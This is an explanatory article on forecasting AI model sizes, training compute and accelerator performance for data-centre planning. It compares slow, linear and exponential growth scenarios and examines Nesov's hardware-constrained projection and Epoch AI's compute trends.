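# Forecasting AI model size and hardware performance, and planning for slow, linear or exponential growth

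## What is being forecast, and which decisions depend on it

Forecasts of AI model size and hardware performance estimate how large AI models will become, how much computation developers will use to train them, and how fast the chips that run them will be. Cloud companies use these forecasts to decide what to build, and electricity suppliers use them to decide how much power to provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Despite this uncertainty, anyone ordering a substation this year needs an estimate of how much power it will have to supply.

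### Parameters and active parameters

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network holds many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 896 experts, 16 of which are selected per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses only 104 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. A model's sparsity is its total parameters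 divided by its active parameters, which is about 27x for Kimi K3. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports about 1 trillion total and 35 billion active parameters for MAI Thinking 1, so its sparsity is about 29x.

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much computation each token costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. It computes about as cheaply as a dense 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to sit in memory, because the next token may go to any expert. (The name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion. The real total is lower because the experts share the rest of the network.)

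The memory needed to store a model's parameters depends on the number format. Kimi K3 stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. A forecast of model size is not much use to anyone buying memory or compute unless it specifies whether it means total or active parameters.

### Training compute

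Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, and an estimate that confuses the two will be wrong.

A simple count gives a good approximation. When a token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs a backward pass, which calculates how the model's error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate result inside the network. Each of those two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the resulting figure of 6 operations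 per parameter per token, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, sets out the same steps for active parameters:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 170 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1.7 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The easiest mistake is to use a model's total parameter count instead of its active one. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI Thinking 1, on 30 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training with the model's 35 billion active parameters, but 1.8 × 10^26, nearly thirty times too much, with its trillion total parameters. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, also counts only the active experts.

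Even among dense models, a larger model doesn't always take more compute to train. The European Commission (2025) gives examples in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.7 times as much. Forecasting training compute therefore requires a forecast of training tokens as well as parameter counts.

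The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this part because it stays small while the context is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). For a dense model of their standard shape with a width of 8,192, the omitted part would take as much computation as the rest of the forward pass at a context of about 98,000 tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts a million. The rule still works for training on ordinary lengths of text, but with standard attention it underestimates the computation needed to train on very long texts.

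An outsider who doesn't know the token count can start from the hardware instead:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which Epoch AI estimates is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Planners can also use this formula to calculate how many chips a run needs and for how long. At 40% utilisation, chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 600,000 chip-days for the 2 × 10^25 FLOP run above, or 10,000 chips for two months.

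Historical figures for training compute are often estimates. Epoch AI gives its "confident" entries a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its "speculative" entries a factor of 31. Definitions of training compute also vary. For models in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, the European Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but not failed experiments. Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model, in a separate column.

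### Accelerator performance

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Its performance is really several quantities, and they improve at different speeds. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* lists NVIDIA's own figures for its Rubin GPU against the previous generation, Blackwell:

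| Quantity | Rubin GPU | Gain over Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in inference (running a trained model) | 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 5x |
| Speed in training | 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.5x |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 terabytes per second | 2.8x |
| Bandwidth of the links between GPUs | 3.6 terabytes per second | 2x |

Both speeds are for a 4-bit number format. Chips generally do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a trend line that switches to a shorter format partway through combines gains from better chips with gains from lower precision.

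Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with it, and for some work it matters more than FLOP/s. When Kimi K3 answers a single user, the hardware has to read 104 billion active parameters, or 52 gigabytes, for each new token. That would take about 2.4 milliseconds at Rubin's bandwidth, while the arithmetic, at 2 operations per parameter, would take about 4 microseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time. (The model would need several chips, but splitting it across them shortens both times by the same factor.) Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users together, so that each read is used for many tokens, but a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth still won't be twice as fast at every task.

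The gap between the compute speed and memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs widened between 2016 and 2025. Compute speed rose nearly 12-fold and memory bandwidth a little over 5-fold, according to *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, a study by Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft Azure.

### Buildings outlast the chips inside them

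Forecasting matters partly because operators can't replace everything in a data centre at once. Stojkovic and colleagues spread the cost of a facility over 15–30 years, networks over 7–10 years and computing equipment over 3–5 years. They also put the working cycle of a server at 4–6 years, so a range of 3–6 years covers both figures for computing equipment.

| What the operator commits to | Typical life | What the choice fixes |
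|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | 15–30 years | Grid capacity, floor space, how much power and heat each rack may have |
| Network | 7–10 years | How fast servers can exchange data |
| Servers and accelerators | 3–6 years | Memory, speed and power draw |

New accelerators arrive about once a year, while new generations of ordinary server processors arrive every two or three years. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of "our annual cadence of delivering a new generation of AI supercomputers" in insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026). If that pace holds, at least fifteen generations of chips will come out during a data center building's lifetime, and most of them have not been designed yet.

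Operators choose a data hall's wiring and cooling based on how much power they expect its servers to draw. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, while Stojkovic and colleagues give 385 watts for a modern server with an ordinary processor. An operator who sized a hall for ordinary servers before the AI boom now has a sound building, but its wiring and cooling are wrong for AI servers.

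The decisions that depend on a forecast fall into the same layers. When operators build a datacenter, they choose the grid connection, cooling and network, so they need to forecast power per rack a decade or more ahead. When they buy servers, they choose whether to take the new generation, skip it or keep the old machines longer, which depends on how much better the next chips will be and how large the models will have grown. Day-to-day decisions, such as which model runs on which chip, are much easier to reverse. The simulation by Stojkovic and colleagues stops at 2030, though a building that opens in 2027 will spend most of its life after 2030, and they warn that uncertainty grows over longer horizons.

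### Slow, linear and exponential growth

Stojkovic and colleagues sort possible futures into slow (sub-linear), medium (linear) and fast (exponential) growth. Write S for the starting size, a for the first year's growth as a fraction of S, and t for the number of years:

- Slow growth: S × (1 + a√t). Each year adds less than the year before.
- Linear growth: S × (1 + at). Each year adds the same amount.
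- Exponential growth: S × (1 + a)^t. Each year multiplies the size by the same factor.

The square root is just a convenient choice for slow growth, and plenty of other flattening curves would do.

The table below shows how a model with 1 trillion parameters in 2026 would grow under each curve if it gained 0.5 trillion in the first year. The last column is a separate case, a model that grows 2.5-fold every year. Sizes are in trillions of parameters, and the figures are illustrative calculations, not predictions.

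| Year | Slow: 1 + 0.5√t | Linear: 1 + 0.5t | Exponential: 1.5^t | Exponential: 2.5^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2028 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 2031 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 98 |
| 2036 | 2.6 | 6 | 58 | 9,500 |

After two years, the 1.5x exponential path is only 12.5% above the linear one, a difference that is hard to detect in records as rough as the ones above. By 2036 the gap is nearly a factor of 10, with models at 58 trillion parameters on the exponential path and 6 trillion on the linear one. A planner who commits to a building in 2028 may have to do so before anyone can tell from the evidence which path models are following.

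A falling percentage growth rate means that growth is no longer exponential, but not necessarily that it is sub-linear. If model size starts at one trillion parameters and increases by half a trillion every year, its growth rate falls from 50% in the first year to 9% in the tenth.

The 2.5x column is included because it is close to the historical rate. Stojkovic and colleagues find that popular models grew by about 139–158% a year over the past decade, a factor of roughly 2.4 to 2.6. Ten more years at 2.5x would take a 1-trillion-parameter model to about 9,500 trillion, and at 4 bits each the parameters alone would fill nearly 5 petabytes. Stojkovic and colleagues also see signs of a slowdown towards linear growth since 2023, and they use linear growth as their baseline to 2030. The two exponential columns end up a factor of about 165 apart, so knowing that growth is exponential is of little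 use without knowing the rate.

### Model size, hardware and demand can grow differently

Model size, hardware performance and user demand can follow different growth patterns. In the baseline used by Stojkovic and colleagues, model size and hardware performance grow linearly, while user requests grow exponentially at a modest 15% a year, which doubles the load in five years. In other scenarios, they vary model growth and hardware growth separately.

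The mixture matters because a data centre feels all three at once. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so, if computing speed is the bottleneck:

Accelerators needed ∝ active parameters × tokens processed ÷ FLOP/s per accelerator

Let model size and accelerator speed each follow one of the three curves above, with a = 0.5, and let the number of tokens grow by 15% a year, which comes to a factor of 4 over ten years. Keep sparsity and utilisation constant. The number of accelerators in 2036, relative to 2026, would then be:

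| Model size | Accelerator speed | Accelerators needed in 2036 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Exponential | 0.2 |
| Linear | Linear | 4 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 4 |
| Linear | Slow | 9 |
| Exponential | Linear | 39 |
| Exponential | Slow | 90 |

If model size and chip performance grow at the same rate, their effects cancel out and demand alone determines the size of the fleet. If they grow at different rates, fleet size also depends on the gap between them. A planner who expects exponential growth in model size but doesn't account for chip performance could misjudge the fleet's size by a factor of more than 20.

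The 15% for demand may well be the weakest number in this calculation. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of research summaries updated in November 2026, and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The growth rate of hardware also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used only the raw figure would have missed more than half of that year's growth in agent capacity.

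## How to project parameter counts

The choice of what to measure matters just as much for model size. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. Stojkovic and colleagues found a far higher rate of 139–158% a year for popular models. The two rates cover different models and different years, and a planner who uses one without checking what it covers could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

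### Choosing which models to count

A series of models that were each the largest yet shows how much memory the biggest machines will need. A series of the most-used models is more helpful to a cloud company, which wants to know what its fleet will serve most of the day. The average of all notable models describes the research field, but few purchasing decisions depend on it.

Many published charts show notable models because Epoch AI keeps a convenient list of them. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses this list, which has 95 models for 2025, and cautions that the list doesn't cover every model.

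A trend in average model size can't by itself predict the size of the largest model, which also depends on how widely sizes vary and how many models developers release. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of model sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of models are within a factor of 10 of the median. The largest of 10 models will then typically be about 35 times the median, and the largest of 100 about 320 times. Increasing the number of models from 10 to 100 would therefore raise the largest size about ninefold, even if the median stayed the same.

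A single very large model can distort the arithmetic mean. If 99 models have 10 billion parameters each and one has 2.8 trillion, the mean is 38 billion, although no model is close to that size.

Record-setters avoid both problems, but there are only a few of them, so one unusual model can change the whole trend.

### Fitting and extending the trend

You can fit exponential growth by plotting the logarithm of each parameter count against the model's release date and finding the best straight line. If you use base-10 logarithms and the line rises by b a year, models grow by a factor of 10^b a year. Some charting software fits the exponential curve to the raw counts instead, which gives the largest recent models too much influence. A 10% error on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, or 280 billion parameters, then counts for more than predicting zero parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

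The projection also depends on which model the trend line starts from. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives 117 million parameters for OpenAI's GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later, and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 two years and nine months after that. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate, since OpenAI never published one. A line from GPT-1 to GPT-4 rises 7.6-fold a year and, extended to the end of 2026, reaches about 3,600 trillion parameters. Starting the line at GPT-3 instead lowers the growth rate to 2.3-fold a year and the 2026 projection to 43 trillion, a reduction of more than 80-fold.

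Bootstrapping shows how sensitive a fit is to which data points are included. The forecaster draws many random samples from the data with replacement, refits the line to each one, and reports the range of growth rates.

Stojkovic and colleagues got the range of 139–158% by fitting separate trends to the median, average and 99th percentile of popular models' sizes. Typical and very large popular models therefore both doubled in size about every nine months. Small differences in the rate compound, so over ten years the lower rate multiplies model size by 6,200 and the upper one by 13,000.

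Total and active parameters also need separate fits, because one can grow while the other shrinks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active ones, since GPT-3 was dense and used all its parameters for every token.

### Why frontier models shrank

Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against the amount of training text. Early scaling laws, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, favoured bigger models, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave better results for the same compute. This finding is now named after their model, Chinchilla.

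At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute equals 120 × parameters². At this ratio, GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have trained a model with only 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. Using 100 times as much compute makes the model only 10 times as large.

Erdil gives four reasons why frontier models got smaller after GPT-4. The first is the move to Chinchilla. The second is demand, because once millions of people were using the models, developers saved money by training smaller ones on even more text than Chinchilla recommends, and by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The third is reasoning models, which generate many tokens before they answer, so each token has to be cheap. The fourth is synthetic training data, which lets a developer use more compute without enlarging the model.

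OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped publishing model sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of the cost of running such systems on NVIDIA H200 chips, he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and said he could easily be off by a factor of 2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, and he guessed it had 400 billion. Both estimates were far below GPT-4's size, though the earlier trend had pointed to nearly 10 trillion parameters by then.

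Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Stojkovic and colleagues, who use linear growth as their baseline, thought sizes might even stop growing.

### What developers released next

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, so these sizes are well documented. The table draws on *Kimi K3*, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), and includes DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

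| Model | First released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31x |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16x |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20x |

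Moonshot AI's largest model grew 2.8-fold in a year, to 2.8 trillion parameters, and then stayed that size for at least a few months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same count for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Mistral's flagship grew by about half in ten months. DeepSeek's models went from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion with V4 Pro in 2026. Two or three models per company are too few to distinguish a linear trend from an exponential one.

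Omdia published its 5% estimate in April 2026, three months before Kimi K3. In BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from using software tools rather than from a larger network. This is a plausible reason for slower growth, but the open-weight record rose by much more between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 than the 28% that five years of 5% annual growth would produce.

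Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI. But the data lack the largest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, so the reported trend probably understates growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If developers had followed the Chinchilla rule, active parameters would have grown by the square root of that, about 2.2-fold a year.

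### How far to trust estimates of closed models

TechInsights (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters. Extrapolating the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gives 10 trillion in the spring of 2025, so if the estimate is right, the decline in model size in 2023 and 2024 delayed the trend by only about a year. If the estimate is several times too high, frontier models may be hardly larger than GPT-4 was.

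Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to estimate the size of closed models by testing them on obscure facts. A network can store only a limited number of facts per parameter, so a model that stores more facts should be larger. He tested 89 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 questions, fitted a line between their scores and the logarithm of their size, and used the line to convert the scores of closed models into sizes. His estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

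Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and got about 1.5 trillion parameters. The code had counted negative scores in each difficulty tier as zero, which raised small models' scores. This made the fitted line too flat, so a high score corresponded to an enormous model. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting only the treatment of negative scores widened the 90% prediction interval from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7. They don't treat 1.5 trillion as the true size either, because the result is so sensitive to the method.

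Even without these errors, small differences in score produce large differences in Li's size estimates. On his original fit, a score higher by 0.05 more than doubles the estimate. His estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in his data, so he could not check the fit at that size.

Active parameter counts are no easier to guess. Before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true 104 billion. A forecaster who includes closed models in a series should mark their parameter counts as estimates and rerun the fit without them.

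### Working from hardware instead of a curve

In a projection published in 2026, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov calculates the largest model that the available machines could serve at an acceptable speed and the largest that developers could afford to train, then takes the smaller of the two. This method does not rely on extending a trend in parameter counts.

**Memory.** A very large model has to be split across scale-up systems, which are groups of accelerators (often a rack) linked closely enough to work as one machine. Each token passes through the systems in turn. Nesov requires 80 tokens per second for each user and assumes that drafting several tokens at once makes generation three times as fast. One pass through all the systems can therefore take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

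He gives half of the memory to the model's parameters and half to the key-value cache, the stored record of each conversation. Let T be the time an accelerator needs to read all of its HBM, and N the number of systems in the line. Reading the parameters takes N × T/2. Each system reads only the share of the cache that belongs to the conversations passing through it at that moment, so the cache adds T/2 in total, however long the line is. This gives the limit:

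(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

NVIDIA's GB200 racks take about 24 milliseconds to read their memory, so N can be at most 2. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of HBM. Half of that holds parameters at half a byte each, so a rack holds one parameter per byte of its HBM. Two racks can therefore serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters. Later racks have more memory and read it faster, which raises the limit to 83 trillion in 2027 and 442 trillion in 2028.

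Nesov estimates training compute from the electrical power one leading company can devote to pretraining, the long first stage of training, assuming three months of work at 40% utilisation. For 2026 models he uses 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100 chips, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. For 2028 he uses 3 gigawatts of newer chips and gets 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

**Active parameters.** Next he needs the best number of training tokens per active parameter, which rises with sparsity. From published experiments, he takes 120 at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. Writing r for this ratio, training compute is 6 × r × (active parameters)², so:

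Active parameters = √(training compute ÷ 6r)

For 2026 this gives √(1.3 × 10^27 ÷ 720), or 1.3 trillion active parameters. At 8x sparsity, the model has about 10 trillion total parameters, well below the memory ceiling.

**Data.** For 2028, the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters at 30x sparsity, which would need 900 trillion training tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, 4.5 times too few. He splits this factor equally between model size and data repetition, so the developer makes the model √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times larger and repeats the data 2.1 times. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion total parameters.

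| Year | Memory ceiling (trillions) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters (trillions) | Sparsity | Total parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20–27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 | 8x | 10 |
| 2027 | 83 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 | 8x | 30 |
| 2028 | 442 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 | 30x | 240 |
| 2029 | 1,700 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 | 30x | 650 |
| 2030 | 2,900 | 1 × 10^29 | 26 | 30x | 790 |
| 2031 | at least 2,900 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 | 30x | 1,400 |

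The last figure is 1.4 quadrillion. From 2026 to 2031 the model grows 2.7-fold a year on average, close to the historical rate for popular models. A smooth curve would not show how uneven that growth is, with the model growing eightfold in 2028 and only about 20% in 2030.

The method may also explain the shrinkage that Erdil found. Developers had enough compute for larger models but could not run them fast enough on the servers available. For 2024, the method gives a best size of 4.2 trillion total parameters, but two servers with eight H100s each could serve only 1.3 trillion at the required speed.

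### Which assumptions carry the result

The jump from 2026 to 2028 is the most surprising part of the projection. More compute accounts for a factor of about 3.9 and the data shortfall for a factor of 1.8. The change in sparsity from 8x to 30x contributes another factor of 3.2, but that change is a judgement about what developers will choose once they have enough memory.

When data run short, Nesov's rule also makes size more sensitive to compute. Combining his formulas gives:

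Total parameters ∝ sparsity × compute^0.75 ÷ √(unique tokens)

with r held fixed. Ten times the compute now buys a model 5.6 times as large, compared with 3.2 times when text is plentiful. The table below reruns his calculation with one assumption changed at a time, and then with all three changed together.

| Assumptions | 2028 (trillions) | 2031 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's own | 240 | 1,400 |
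| 400 trillion unique tokens | 170 | 1,000 |
| Half the pretraining compute | 140 | 850 |
| Sparsity stays at 8x | 75 | 450 |
| All three changes | 32 | 190 |

None of these changes is extreme. Doubling the data is well within the uncertainty. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI projections that developers will exhaust the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for the shortage in pretraining.

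The power assumption looks moderate compared with recent growth. Nesov assumes each leading company will grow from 1–2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 10 gigawatts two years later and 40 gigawatts by the end of 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2024 and again in 2025. Two more years of tripling would take it from 2 gigawatts to 18.

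The share of that power used for a single training run is less certain. Nesov puts pretraining's share at between a sixth and a third of a company's power, but outsiders can't easily check this because US developers have not directly reported their training compute in recent years, according to Stanford HAI. If the largest run behind a 2026 model used only 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's formula would give 3 trillion parameters at 8x sparsity instead of 10 trillion.

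### Objections to the projection

Readers first questioned Nesov's assumption that frontier companies will stay at 8x sparsity until 2027, since open-weight models already have 16 to 31 times as many total parameters as active ones. He replied that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they lack the compute to train models with more active parameters. For a given total size, a model with more active parameters performs better, so a company with enough compute will use them. His own ceiling on model size partly supports this, because at 30x the best model for 2026 would have about 30 trillion parameters, slightly too many for the available racks. But his calculation doesn't rule out 15x or 20x.

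A second objection was about the size of today's models. Jensen Huang's slides at NVIDIA's 2026 developer conference included a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters, and one critic took this as a sign that OpenAI's models are about that large. Nesov thought the figure was left over from GPT-4. The critic answered that Huang had used 1.8 trillion two years earlier, so the number had changed. Neither had a figure from OpenAI, and the dispute will last as long as the companies keep model sizes secret.

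The same critic argued that Nesov should use a newer scaling law, Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute. That would make models smaller, but only modestly once data are scarce. Doubling the ratio also doubles the tokens a model of a given size needs, so the data shortfall grows and cancels most of the change. In the 2028 calculation, total parameters fall by only 16%. The greater worry is how far either law must be extrapolated. The Farseer experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the 2031 model would use about 73 million times as much.

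Other readers questioned the data limit, since companies may also have images, video and code from their users. More data would mean smaller models, but model size would shrink only by the square root of the increase in data, as the table above shows. Code may also be worth less per token than ordinary text, which would favor larger models.

The memory ceiling is somewhat flexible. DeepSeek-V3 already spreads its experts over many servers, beyond the limit that Nesov sets, although the extra communication gets harder to manage as models grow. A higher ceiling wouldn't change his figures from 2028 onwards, because training compute is the tighter limit by then, but a lower ceiling could. The ceiling of 442 trillion parameters depends on Kyber, a large NVIDIA rack design, and one reader cited reports of delays. With only the 2027 racks, companies couldn't serve a 240-trillion-parameter model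 at the required speed, though they could serve the 75-trillion-parameter version with 8x sparsity.

Model size also depends on whether customers would pay for such a model. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to about 100 trillion parameters, would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1–10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Nesov puts the price of his 2028 model at about $165 per million, because it has only six times as many active parameters as his 2026 model and he expects newer chips to make each operation 1.8 times cheaper. Active parameters and the cache account for most of the cost, so he sees little reason for companies to keep total parameters low and regards his projected sizes as roughly the minimum to expect. His argument works only if higher sparsity improves the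 model enough to justify the extra memory.

### Extending the projections to 2036

The table below projects the size of the largest model. Every row except the last starts from Kimi K3's documented 2.8 trillion parameters. The linear row adds 1.8 trillion a year, the difference between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The figures after 2031 go beyond the published projections.

| Method | 2028 (trillions) | 2031 (trillions) | 2036 (trillions) |
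|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia's 5% a year | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Linear | 6.4 | 12 | 21 |
| Popular-model rate, 139–158% a year | 16–19 | 220–320 | 17,000–37,000 |
| Nesov's method | 240 | 1,400 | about 9,500 |

The exponential row applies a growth rate from popular models to a record-setting model, so it has the weakness described at the start of the section. It is still useful as an upper case for anyone who doesn't accept Nesov's assumptions about sparsity.

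The 2036 figure in the last row depends on compute continuing to grow about 1.7-fold a year, the pace Nesov gives for 2029 to 2031. A developer would then have to train on the same 200 trillion tokens about seven times. Nesov considers his rule for splitting the shortfall plausible only up to four or five repetitions, and on this path models would pass five in about 2033.

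## How to project training compute

Projecting model size from hardware, as Nesov does, first requires a projection of training compute. The usual starting point is growth of 4x to 5x a year, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 from models released up to May of that year.

### The historical trend

Epoch AI found similar rates for several groups of models:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
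|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| All notable models | 2022–2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x |
| Ten largest runs at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Ten largest runs at any time | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Ten largest language-model runs | after mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

Two years of data alone give a very imprecise estimate of growth. Over a decade, the interval in the second row runs from 58-fold to 50-billion-fold growth.

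The rate after 2018 also depends on whether you include two unusual models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They learned the board game Go by playing against themselves, and most of their compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, which makes a ten-year projection 11 times smaller.

The fastest growth in the data seems to come from catching up. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017, but growth for the largest of them slowed to about 5x a year once they had caught up with the biggest systems in the rest of AI, around the time of GPT-3. Epoch AI suggests a similar explanation for the slowdown in 2018, but isn't confident in it. Before then, experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed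 large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 to two later record-setting models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The last two rows below use the growth rates that a forecaster would have estimated in 2020 from earlier models alone.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
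| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual run | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 4x a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3.2x a year (notable models to 2020) | 0.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x a year (ten largest runs to 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 27 × 10^25 |

The 4x and 5x rows fit well, but Epoch AI had already used GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to estimate those rates, so the last two rows are the fairer test. The correct answer lies between their projections, which differ by a factor of about 15 after three and a half years.

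### Spending, price-performance and training time

A growth rate is easier to judge once you know what has been growing. One way to break it up starts from the budget:

Training compute = spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × training time × utilisation

An H100 costs about $25,000, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so $1 billion buys 40,000 of them. At a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, they would do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. (The $1 billion covers only the chips, without the network, building or power.)

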